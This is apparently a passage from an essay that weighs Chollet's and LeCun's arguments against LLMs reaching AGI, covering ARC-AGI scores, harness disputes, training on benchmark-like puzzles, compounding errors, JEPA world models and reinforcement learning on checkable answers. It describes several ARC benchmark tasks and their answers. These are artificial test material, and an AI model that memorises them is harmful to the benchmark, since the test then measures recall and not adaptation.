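In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One public task includes this pair, in which # marks a colored cell and the gaps in the output are only for readability.

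```
Input:      Output:

# . #       # . #   . . .   # . #
. . .       . . .   . . .   . . .
. # .       . # .   . . .   . # .

. . .   . . .   . . .
            . . .   . . .   . . .
            . . .   . . .   . . .

            . . .   # . #   . . .
            . . .   . . .   . . .
            . . .   . # .   . . .
```

The solver then has to produce the output for a new input:

```
# . #
# . #
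# # .
```

The output has a copy of the small grid in each position where the small grid has a colored cell. The answer therefore contains six copies, and the blocks at the top center, middle and bottom right are empty.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules take more steps to work out. The ARC Prize team says in *ARC-AGI-3* that people need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 for one from the first version. In a simplified task of this kind, a strip along the top of the first grid holds a small blue shape with one hole and a small red shape with two. Below the strip are large gray shapes with various outlines. In the output, a gray shape with two holes has turned red and another with one hole has turned blue. In the second example, the strip holds a yellow shape with one hole and a pink shape with three, and a gray shape with three holes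 turns pink. In the test grid, the strip holds an orange shape with two holes and a purple one with four, and below it is a gray shape with four holes, which should turn purple. The solver has to realize that the strip is a key, that only the number of holes matters, and that the key is different in each grid.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, can sometimes click on a cell, and gets no instructions, not even about how to win. In one public game, the screen shows a container, paint and a small pattern in the top left corner. One key turns the container, and another dips it in the paint. Which side gets painted depends on how the container is turned. The player has to work out that the goal is to copy the pattern by turning the container and then dipping it. Harder levels then add new rules.

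### From 0% to 87.5% on the first version

LLMs barely improved on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although models had grown enormously and had come to do well on most other benchmarks. Many failures on other tests shrank steadily as models grew, so the slow progress on ARC-AGI-1 is some of the best evidence for premise 4, that more scaling will not supply the missing ability.

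In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 tasks that ARC Prize had kept off the internet, combining six attempts at each task into an answer. With 1,024 attempts per task, it scored 87.5%. Chollet had told Patel that average people scored about 85%.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and that it fixed what he considered the basic limitation of LLMs. Outsiders did not know how o3 worked, but he speculated that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, each of which served as a program written in ordinary language, while another model judged which were promising. That would be close to the combination he had recommended, but he saw two differences. A computer can run a real program to check whether it reproduces the examples, whereas another model has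 to judge a plan in English and may judge it badly. He also speculated that o3 depended on reasoning examples that experts had written or labeled.

Chollet regarded o3's result as a defeat for the kind of scaling companies had practiced until 2023. No amount of extra computing power, he wrote, would have got GPT-4 to the same score. *ARC-AGI-3* supports him on this, reporting that the newest LLMs without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Skeptics and others dispute whether o3 was still an LLM in the sense the skeptics had meant, but the component that Chollet had called very hard arrived six months later. The result is therefore consistent with his version of premise 4 but damages premise 5.

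### Results on the later versions

The best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, from a team at NVIDIA, solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The leading commercial models were scoring around 90% by mid-2026.

AI scores started near zero again on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure means that people can solve every game, and in practice that at least two of the ten testers who tried it completed all the levels. The AI figure measures efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a fairly good human player needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human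 number of moves, so a model could finish every level just within the limit and still score only 4%.

Ordinary people also fall short of 100% by this measure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but a low figure is likely anyway because testers who gave up on a game got no credit for the levels they didn't reach.

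The table combines the launch results with ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 20, 2026.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing power | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
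| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| October 13, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from two models that scored under 1% in the spring of 2026. Their mistakes looked much as Chollet's theory would predict. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key turned a container and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two and scored zero. GPT-5.5 treated the same game as a simulation of sand. Both models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and then wasted moves on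 rules that didn't apply.

Winning a level didn't always help on the next one either. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character. On the second level, where the player has to push shapes into matching outlines, that assumption made the model's strategy useless.

### Two harnesses, two scores

A harness is the software that passes a model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize used the same simple harness for every model. After each move, the model received the new screen and its own earlier replies, but not the private reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness cut off the oldest part.

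In July 2026, OpenAI argued that these rules had hidden what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The model could see its earlier moves but not its reasoning for them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. OpenAI changed two settings to ones it already used in its products. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record got too long, it had the model summarize the older part instead of losing it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

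ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses and given them only three of the games to work from. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On a different game, the same model scored zero with or without it. A programmer can put a good strategy for certain games into a harness, and the score then measures the programmer's intelligence along with the model's.

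According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet distinguished OpenAI's settings from harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it, which he ruled out. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, as long as ARC Prize reported them and their cost. ARC Prize now has two official test conditions. The Standard harness is minimal, is the same for all companies, and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own tools for managing memory, including reasoning that outsiders cannot read.

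ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Each score is the best of six runs with different amounts of reasoning. The amount hardly mattered with the adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", but scores with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Much of the early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both with the Standard harness. But its title overstates the harness's role, since the new model alone brought a gain of 55 points in under two months, and the new harness added another 37.

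The gap matters because premise 1, that the model fails, depends on which condition is used. With the adapter, Astra does not fail ARC-AGI-3 in any ordinary sense. With the Standard harness, it falls well short of the human baseline, though it scores above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, which was based on easier public games. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, because deciding what to write down is part of the task. That is a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but the adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, since human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier without relying on notes.

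The harness also casts doubt on part of the spring analysis. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 may have kept changing their theories partly because they could not see the reasoning behind their earlier moves. OpenAI said it looked into this because of ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5. Poor elicitation can't explain all the failures, since GPT-5.6 Sol still got only 38.3% on the easier public games with the better settings. But the harness does show that inferring a missing ability from a failure (premise 2) requires as much care with games as it did with Marcus's prompts about grape juice and lost keys.

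*Results* doesn't state which harness produced each of the October and November scores. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which can only have come from the adapter, so the later scores above 97% probably came from it too.

### Astra's moves and its notation

ARC Prize was more surprised by how few moves Astra needed than by its passing the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer. The baseline was the median number of moves among only those people who completed the level.

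Before the launch, the ARC Prize team expected that AI systems would need much more exploration than people even in the games they solved, and that this difference between humans and machines would persist. The team now says this holds for systems that search by brute force but not for the leading models, which tend either to miss the point of a game or, once they have worked out its rules, to play it about as efficiently as people do.

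The number of moves matters more to Chollet's theory than the score, because moves stand for E in his formula, the experience a system needs to acquire a skill. He had always said that LLMs could be highly skilled but needed vast amounts of experience. Within each new game, Astra needed about half as many moves as a typical successful player.

Astra's notes are harder to interpret. With the Standard harness, it made up a shorthand for each game. One note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for the order in which to lengthen and shorten the game's colored mechanisms. Another gave the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing. Others listed where to click on the screen for each operation. Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar in July, translating games into algebra and writing down equations for reflections, according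 to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

In a separate test, Astra could write and run code, and it built a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find paths, then added one for fighting and another for guards that move. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize doesn't compare these results with those of people, who had no such tools.

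In 2024, Chollet described program synthesis to Patel as assembling basic operations, like those of a small programming language, into a program for the task at hand. Astra's notes look very much like that, and Astra even made up the language. A skeptic could fairly object that a model trained on huge amounts of code has seen many small languages, and that notes on a screen don't show what the network computed. Neither point saves the claim that LLMs can only fetch. If fetching and recombining old pieces can produce a working account of an unpublished game in fewer moves than a person needs, then it does what Chollet said required something else.

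### Training on similar puzzles, and cost

Long before o3, Chollet warned that a company could cheat on ARC by generating millions of similar puzzles and training a model on them. Some would overlap with the hidden test, so the model could pass from memory. When Patel asked whether a score of 80% on ARC within a year would mean that LLMs were on track for AGI, Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes," but added that the model's developers should not have tried to anticipate the test when training it.

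OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. Those tasks are meant for training, and the private tasks were different. But when ARC Prize published the result, it had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

The evidence is stronger for later models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, each of which stands for a color. The prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the colors, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so its training must have included a good deal of ARC material. The paper argues that developers have, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that a high score on the first two versions may no longer require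 much adaptation. Scores on the third version are consistent with this. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, got 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

The team designed the third version to be harder to anticipate. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the private ones are more difficult and use mostly different rules. The designers rejected games that resembled existing video games or one another. In one check, they judged two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was much shorter than two separate programs.

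A company could still train its models on thousands of home-made games with unlabeled keys and hidden goals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% within ten weeks of one another. That could mean that general ability reached the necessary level at all three at about the same time, or that all three had started to practice for this kind of test. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies don't publish their training data. The games measure the formula's E well, but a model that had practiced on similar games would also start with a larger P, so its intelligence, as Chollet defines it, would be lower than its score suggests.

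Even in the worst case, models would have had to learn a general way of exploring unknown games from the practice games, because the private games have their own rules. Three years earlier, critics would have called that adaptation. They can still make the weaker claim that models adapt only within broad families of tasks that resemble their training. *ARC-AGI-3* already made this claim in April 2026, arguing that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of the field and a machine can check the answers, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. The games don't test this claim properly, because success in them can also be checked automatically and the player can see when a level is won.

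Cost is a weaker objection. ARC Prize put the cost of o3 at $4,560 per task at the setting that scored 87.5%, and $26 at the cheaper setting. It had paid people about $5 per task. The adapter run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed. ARC Prize says that most of this money pays for people's time, and that the electricity needed to match the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

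A system that needs hundreds of dollars to learn a simple game is obviously inefficient, but not by Chollet's formula, which counts information rather than money or energy. ARC-AGI-3's designers considered measuring time and computing power but chose to count only moves. Anyone who now cites cost as evidence against a system's intelligence is using a different definition of intelligence from the one that made ARC important to the argument.

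### Whether the goalposts moved

When a model passes an ARC test, ARC Prize releases another that models fail. To critics, this looks like raising the standard for AGI so that no model can meet it.

ARC Prize replies that it never offered any version as proof of AGI, and the documents mostly support this. The post on o3 said that passing ARC-AGI-1 was not the same as achieving AGI, and that ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022, well before any LLM came close to passing the first version. *ARC-AGI-3*, which appeared when the best model scored 0.5%, says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, which is a moving target by definition. ARC Prize was consistent in its response to Astra. It called the result a major milestone but, with Knoop writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", declined to call it AGI because the games have fixed rules and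 clear goals, unlike the real world.

It makes sense for researchers to keep designing tests for whatever gap remains. But if passing such a test was never going to show that AGI was near, failing it showed only that a gap existed, not how long the gap would take to close. Chollet drew a stronger conclusion from the failures in 2024, when he cited ARC as evidence that LLMs had no ability to adapt and that further scaling would not lead to AGI.

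How long each version of the test lasted provides some evidence about timing. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. A model reached 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 within 15 months of the test's release, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in a little over five months. These intervals show that a near-zero score on a new, carefully designed test had become a poor reason to expect a long wait. AGI still might not be close, because the next version could stay difficult for longer.

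Chollet also wrote in the post on o3 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't depend on any single benchmark. ARC Prize says it is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and for AI systems that improve themselves. Few people could pass a test of either, so failing one would not make a model fall short of AGI by Chollet's criterion.

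## LeCun's claims about compounding errors and the physical world

Yann LeCun's examples of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI usually come from daily life. A ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He has given three main reasons why LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence: their errors accumulate as answers get longer, text contains too little about the physical world, and LLMs retrieve solutions but cannot invent them. Each is meant to explain why more scaling will not help, as premise 4 requires. The reasons don't depend on one another, so each needs its own test.

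### Compounding errors

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, includes his argument about errors. Each token that an LLM writes has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is *e* for every token, and the errors are independent of one another, then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is right is:

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LLMs were already writing sensible 1,000-token answers when LeCun gave the interview, so either *e* was far below 1% or the formula leaves something out.

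LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". The formula also assumes that a model cannot repair its mistakes. If it fixed 99% of them, the rate of unrepaired errors would fall from 1% to 0.01% per token, and a 1,000-token answer would be right about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Some tokens also matter more than others. If only ten of the thousand could ruin the answer, and the model got each of those wrong 1% of the time, the answer would again be right about 90% of the time.

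Repairing errors delays the decline in accuracy but doesn't prevent it. If *e*, the rate of unrepaired errors, is 0.0001 per token, an answer of 100,000 tokens is right only about 0.005% of the time. LeCun is therefore correct that any constant rate of unrepaired errors will make a long enough answer almost certainly wrong. But the length at which half the answers are right is roughly 0.69/*e*, so cutting *e* to a tenth makes that length ten times greater. The formula supports premise 4 only if something stops developers from reducing *e*, and nothing in the formula implies that.

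Fridman asked whether a model might recover from its errors, since training text is mostly correct. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on the 80% or so of questions that people commonly ask, but that there are far too many other prompts to cover. He said people had made models talk nonsense by adding random characters to a prompt or swapping a few words for foreign ones. Like Marcus's argument about training distributions, this is a reason to expect errors on unusual prompts, but it doesn't show that errors must accumulate on ordinary ones.

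One mistake can also lead to others. A model commenting on a chess game might write that a player has lost her queen when she hasn't. Chess books rarely contain that mistake, so the model is then continuing a text unlike those it trained on, and it may go on as if the queen were gone. A model that has practiced on its own flawed attempts is more likely to go back and correct the sentence.

The formula fits some puzzle results, such as DeepSeek-R1's scores on the Tower of Hanoi. But GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 actions. If each action had carried a 1% chance of an error that was never repaired, the chance of writing a correct plan that long would have been about 3 in 100 million.

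The best evidence on longer work comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure had been about an hour.

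If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, as in LeCun's formula, these horizons imply error rates. A one-hour horizon means a 50% chance of failure for each hour's worth of human work, and a 27-hour horizon means about a 2.5% chance. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks, but the rate of unrepaired errors evidently fell a lot in 20 months.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, where a model can run its code and see that something is broken. Mistakes are harder to catch in work that no machine can check. A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Under the same assumption of constant risk, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Compounding error explains well why long tasks are harder than short ones and why reliability lags behind ability, but the argument that it would prevent LLMs from ever doing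 long tasks has failed.

### The object on the table

LeCun made a bolder claim about text. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too, but "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that no machine trained on text would ever learn it, not even a "GPT 5000".

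GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months later, could answer the question easily. LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the fact down, but a model can learn what its training text only implies. Stories mention waiters who carry glasses on trays and coffee that spills when somebody bumps a table, and these make sense only if things usually move with whatever they rest on. Fridman made this point in 2024, using jokes about knocking over a cup as an example. LeCun answered that people don't bother to say what everyone already knows, and that most of what babies learn about the world never gets into text.

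An experiment with the board game Othello supports Fridman. Researchers trained a small language model only on sequences of legal moves, and it developed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. This shows that symbols can be enough to reconstruct a hidden situation, but not how well this works for the physical world, which is vastly more complex than a board with 64 squares. GPT-4's answer doesn't settle that either, because the model could also take images as input and may not have learned everything from text.

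LeCun has replied to a similar success on a different question. Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, once asked ChatGPT what happens when you hold a sheet of paper by both ends and let go with your left hand. Its answer was that the paper would float toward the left hand. In early 2025, about two years later, it gave the correct answer, that the left side would drop while the right hand held the other side in place.

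LeCun suggested that somebody at OpenAI might have seen the question and trained the model on the answer. He added that there are endlessly many such questions, so no company can train a model on all of them. When Kantrowitz showed him a convincing AI-generated video of a man kicking his legs, LeCun said that more data can always fix a particular situation but that this only makes up for a lack of understanding. Another video supported his point. The prompt was for a car driving into a haystack, but the generator showed hay growing out of the hood of a parked car.

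The suggestion about the paper question is plausible, as is Marcus's similar worry about his own published examples. The argument that there are endless such questions is weaker. A child also sees only a limited number of falling objects, and nobody concludes that the child cannot understand falling. A learner can handle new cases if it picks up a rule that covers them, and LeCun's argument depends on the assumption that LLMs do not.

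Some evidence supports his view. In one simple simulated environment, LLMs of the GPT-4 period knew facts about individual objects but could not combine them into a correct plan for moving and placing those objects. By 2024, though, LeCun had narrowed the claim. He told Fridman that an LLM could plan a trip from New York to Paris, down to the level that words can describe, if developers trained it to, but that it could not plan how to get up from a chair. That may well be right, but it is a claim about controlling a body, whereas his earlier example of pushing a table was a question in words about physics.

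### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun argues that text is too poor a source of information, partly by comparing the amount of data used to train an LLM with the amount that reaches a child's brain through the eyes by age four. He gave one version of this calculation to Fridman in 2024 and another to Kantrowitz a year later.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each | 3 × 10¹³ tokens at 3 bytes each |
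| Total text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's hours awake | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Data from the eyes | 20 million bytes per second | 2 million bytes per second |
| Total visual data | about 10¹⁵ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's data compared with the LLM's | about 50 times as much | about the same |

The child's advantage in data disappeared within a year, mostly because LeCun cut his estimate of what arrives through the eyes to a tenth of the earlier figure. He drew the same conclusion both times. But if a child and an LLM receive equal amounts of data, the difference between them would have to come from the kind of data or the way each learns. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still using the comparison at a conference in Paris in July 2026.

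Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. Fridman objected that language is already compressed. The sentence "the bridge is out" takes 17 bytes, while a minute of looking at a blank wall delivers about 120 million by LeCun's later figure. People born blind receive almost none of the visual data and still develop normal intelligence. LeCun can partly answer the point about blindness, because he thinks touch carries about as much data as vision.

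The child doesn't start from nothing, either. Fridman suggested in 2022 that evolution had given cats and people much of their grasp of physics. LeCun thought they learn nearly all of it, although he accepted that some drives, such as a baby's urge to stand and walk, are built in. If evolution contributed a lot, counting only the data since birth overstates how efficiently the child learns.

The calculation is better evidence for LeCun's claim that sensory data is easy to get. He estimates that people upload about 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour. If he is right, the obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a system that learns from video as well as a baby learns from looking around.

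### World models and JEPA

LeCun doesn't think the method behind LLMs will work on video. An LLM's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so the model can assign a probability to each one. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, because the future is, as he told The Decoder, "basically an infinite list of possibilities". If a camera pans across a room, you can predict that a wall will come into view but not the texture of the carpet. LeCun and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years training systems to predict pixels, and he says these systems never learned good representations of images or video.

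His alternative is to predict only what is predictable. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he compares this to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume while ignoring where each molecule is. He calls his design a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). For video, the training goes as follows:

1. Take a clip, *x*, and make a copy, *x′*, with a large part hidden.
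2. Run both through an encoder, E, a network that turns each clip into a list of numbers called its representation.
3. Have a second network, the predictor P, estimate the full clip's representation from that of the copy.
4. Adjust the networks to reduce the distance between P(E(*x′*)) and E(*x*).

The system never has to redraw the hidden part, so the encoder E can leave out the carpet. But if E leaves out everything and gives the same numbers for every clip, the distance in step 4 is zero even though the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the difficult part of the training.

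A world model, in LeCun's sense, predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. A machine could then try out sequences of actions in its model and choose the one that ends closest to its goal. His example is a driver beside a cliff who knows, without trying it, that turning the wheel the wrong way would send the car over the edge.

The idea has had some success. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tested it with a method psychologists use on infants. Babies tend to stare longer at impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A video model can show a similar response if its predictions are less accurate for impossible clips than for possible ones. V-JEPA, the video version of the design, showed signs of understanding that objects keep their shape and continue to exist when hidden. Systems that predicted pixels, and LLMs that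 could process video, scored closer to chance. V-JEPA learned from natural video alone, which, as The Decoder observes, counts against the view that a machine needs built-in knowledge of physics.

Garrido and colleagues provide better support for LeCun than his table example did. The LLMs of early 2025 could answer many physics questions in words and still fail to detect physically impossible events in videos. But recognizing an impossible event is very different from planning how to clear a table, and LLMs have changed a great deal since then.

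LeCun left Meta after 12 years to develop world models at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. The company was seeking a $3.5 billion valuation before it launched, according to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025). By April 2026 it had raised more than $1 billion, according to *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026).

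So far, AMI has more investor confidence than results, and the main published evidence for JEPA comes from LeCun's time at Meta. Investor confidence proves little, as LeCun himself warned in 2025: he said anyone who put $5 billion into a five-person startup with the supposed secret of AGI would be making a huge mistake. At Brown he said that researchers might, "at the very best", be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. This is his version of premise 5, and his reason was that AI has turned out harder than expected for 70 years.

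### Retrieval and invention

In the same 2025 interview, Kantrowitz asked LeCun why systems that had memorized so much human knowledge had made no discoveries. LeCun answered that LLMs in their purest form cannot invent anything new. He thought they might soon answer almost any reasonable question, so that using one would feel like having a PhD at your side. But he said it would really be "a system with gigantic memory and retrieval ability" that could not invent solutions to new problems. He considered inventing such solutions the essence of a PhD. He thought LLMs were even worse at asking the right questions than at solving problems set by others.

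By November 2026, AI systems built on LLMs had solved famous open problems in mathematics, which no system could have done by looking up the answer. That refutes the claim about solving problems, unless these systems no longer count as LLMs. LeCun could argue that they don't, since he told Manyika that a "pure LLM" doesn't search for solutions, and that a system is no longer pure if it generates many candidate answers and has a separate network choose the best. The discoveries are weaker evidence about whether LLMs can ask good questions, because people had posed these problems long before.

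When the 2025 statement recirculated in September 2026, LeCun wrote that it was still true. As evidence, he said that there were still no domestic robots, that self-driving cars still fell short, and that machines learned much more slowly than a teenager or house cat.

These examples predate the claim they were used to defend. In the January 2022 interview, LeCun used the teenager to argue that machines lack background knowledge of the world, since a person can learn to drive in about 20 hours and a computer cannot do so properly even with millions of hours of simulated practice. He mentioned the house cat because he thought it had more common sense than the best AI systems, despite having only about 800 million neurons. Both examples were about common sense and how fast animals learn, not about discoveries.

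Earlier in the 2025 interview with Kantrowitz, LeCun said that the real difficulty was to build a system that can solve new problems without training on them. He gave learning to drive as an example of how quickly people manage in new situations. He had therefore connected new problems with physical tasks before LLMs began to make discoveries.

Even so, robots test a different claim from the one that recirculated. Hundreds of millions of people already know how to drive and load a dishwasher, so a robot doesn't need to invent anything to do these tasks. It needs perception, control of a body and fast learning. A mathematician can prove a new theorem without ever having learned to drive, and most people who drive well will never prove one. LeCun made much the same point to Fridman in 2024 when he cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and calculus are easy for computers but things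 any child can do are hard. If the paradox holds, a machine's failure to load a dishwasher is weak evidence about whether it can invent.

GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 shows that the claim about slow learning doesn't hold for LLMs in every new situation, but it doesn't refute what LeCun says about the physical world.

### Robots and self-driving cars

Driving is mixed evidence for LeCun's claims about the physical world, because some cars can now drive themselves but none learned to do it in 20 hours. LeCun usually sets the standard at Level 5, the top of the industry's scale, where a car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a person could. No car has reached it. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020, first around Phoenix and later in other American cities. Its cars stay within areas that the company has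 approved, and they depend on enormous amounts of driving data and engineering.

Neither fact is much evidence about scaling LLMs, because companies developed self-driving cars largely by other methods. Twenty hours is also an odd standard for a product, since a company has to train its system only once and can then copy it into every car, while each teenager starts from the beginning. Slow learning matters much more in places that change constantly or differ from one another, such as homes.

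Household robots are therefore a better case for LeCun. Many developers now build them on vision-language-action models, which extend an LLM to take in camera images and output movements. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of his Davos talk that January, he argued that neither these models nor LLMs would produce a robot that can clear a dinner table. The startup Physical Intelligence had come fairly close in 2025, when a robot running one of its models tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. But the robot made frequent mistakes and was far from reliable enough to handle dishes unsupervised.

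Clumsy, expensive machinery can't fully explain why robots struggle with housework, because people can already cook and clean by operating some existing robots remotely. A skeptic of LeCun's argument could also blame a shortage of training data. The web contains trillions of words but very few recordings of which motor commands make a robot pick up a wet glass. If that is the main problem, companies could solve it by collecting more recordings, and premise 4 would be false for robots too. LeCun thinks they would have to keep collecting recordings forever, because every kitchen is different.

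How much robots matter for AGI depends on premise 3. The usual definition covers only intellectual tasks, so a system could qualify without being able to do physical tasks. LeCun dislikes the term "AGI" because he considers human intelligence specialized rather than general. He aims for machines that understand the physical world and plan in it as animals and people do. LLMs were still far from meeting that standard at the end of 2026.

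## What reasoning models added, and whether it counts as scaling

Premise 4 is that more scaling will not supply the missing ability. Reasoning models now pass many of the tests that LLMs used to fail, so how well this premise has held up depends on whether training an LLM to reason counts as scaling it. The usual definition of scaling allows either answer, because it requires keeping the same basic design but doesn't specify the kind of training.

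### How an LLM learns to reason

Developers start from a base model, an LLM whose only training so far is predicting the next token of ordinary text. This stage is pretraining. They then give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, describe a simplified version of the method DeepSeek used for its model R1:

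1. Sample a group of attempts at the same problem, each with its working and a final answer.
2. Have a program score each final answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Give each attempt a weight, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the parameters to make the tokens of positively weighted attempts more likely and those of negatively weighted attempts less likely.

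If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight are right, each right attempt gets only +0.58, because a success on an easy problem teaches the model less. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

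The program doesn't check the working. The model learns to check a result, or to go back and try another approach, because attempts with these steps tend to end in right answers. Wen and colleagues prove that the training makes sound reasoning more likely if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. But flawed working that reaches the right answer by luck earns the same reward, so the training can strengthen bad habits too.

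### Computing power, tools and memory

A reasoning model still writes one token at a time. Each token of reasoning gives the network another round of computation and a place to store an intermediate result for later use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes o1 as having extra time to generate and refine its reasoning before it answers. A user can use even more computation by running many attempts and combining their answers. When ARC Prize tested o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the model reached its highest score using about 172 times as much computing power as at the lower-compute setting.

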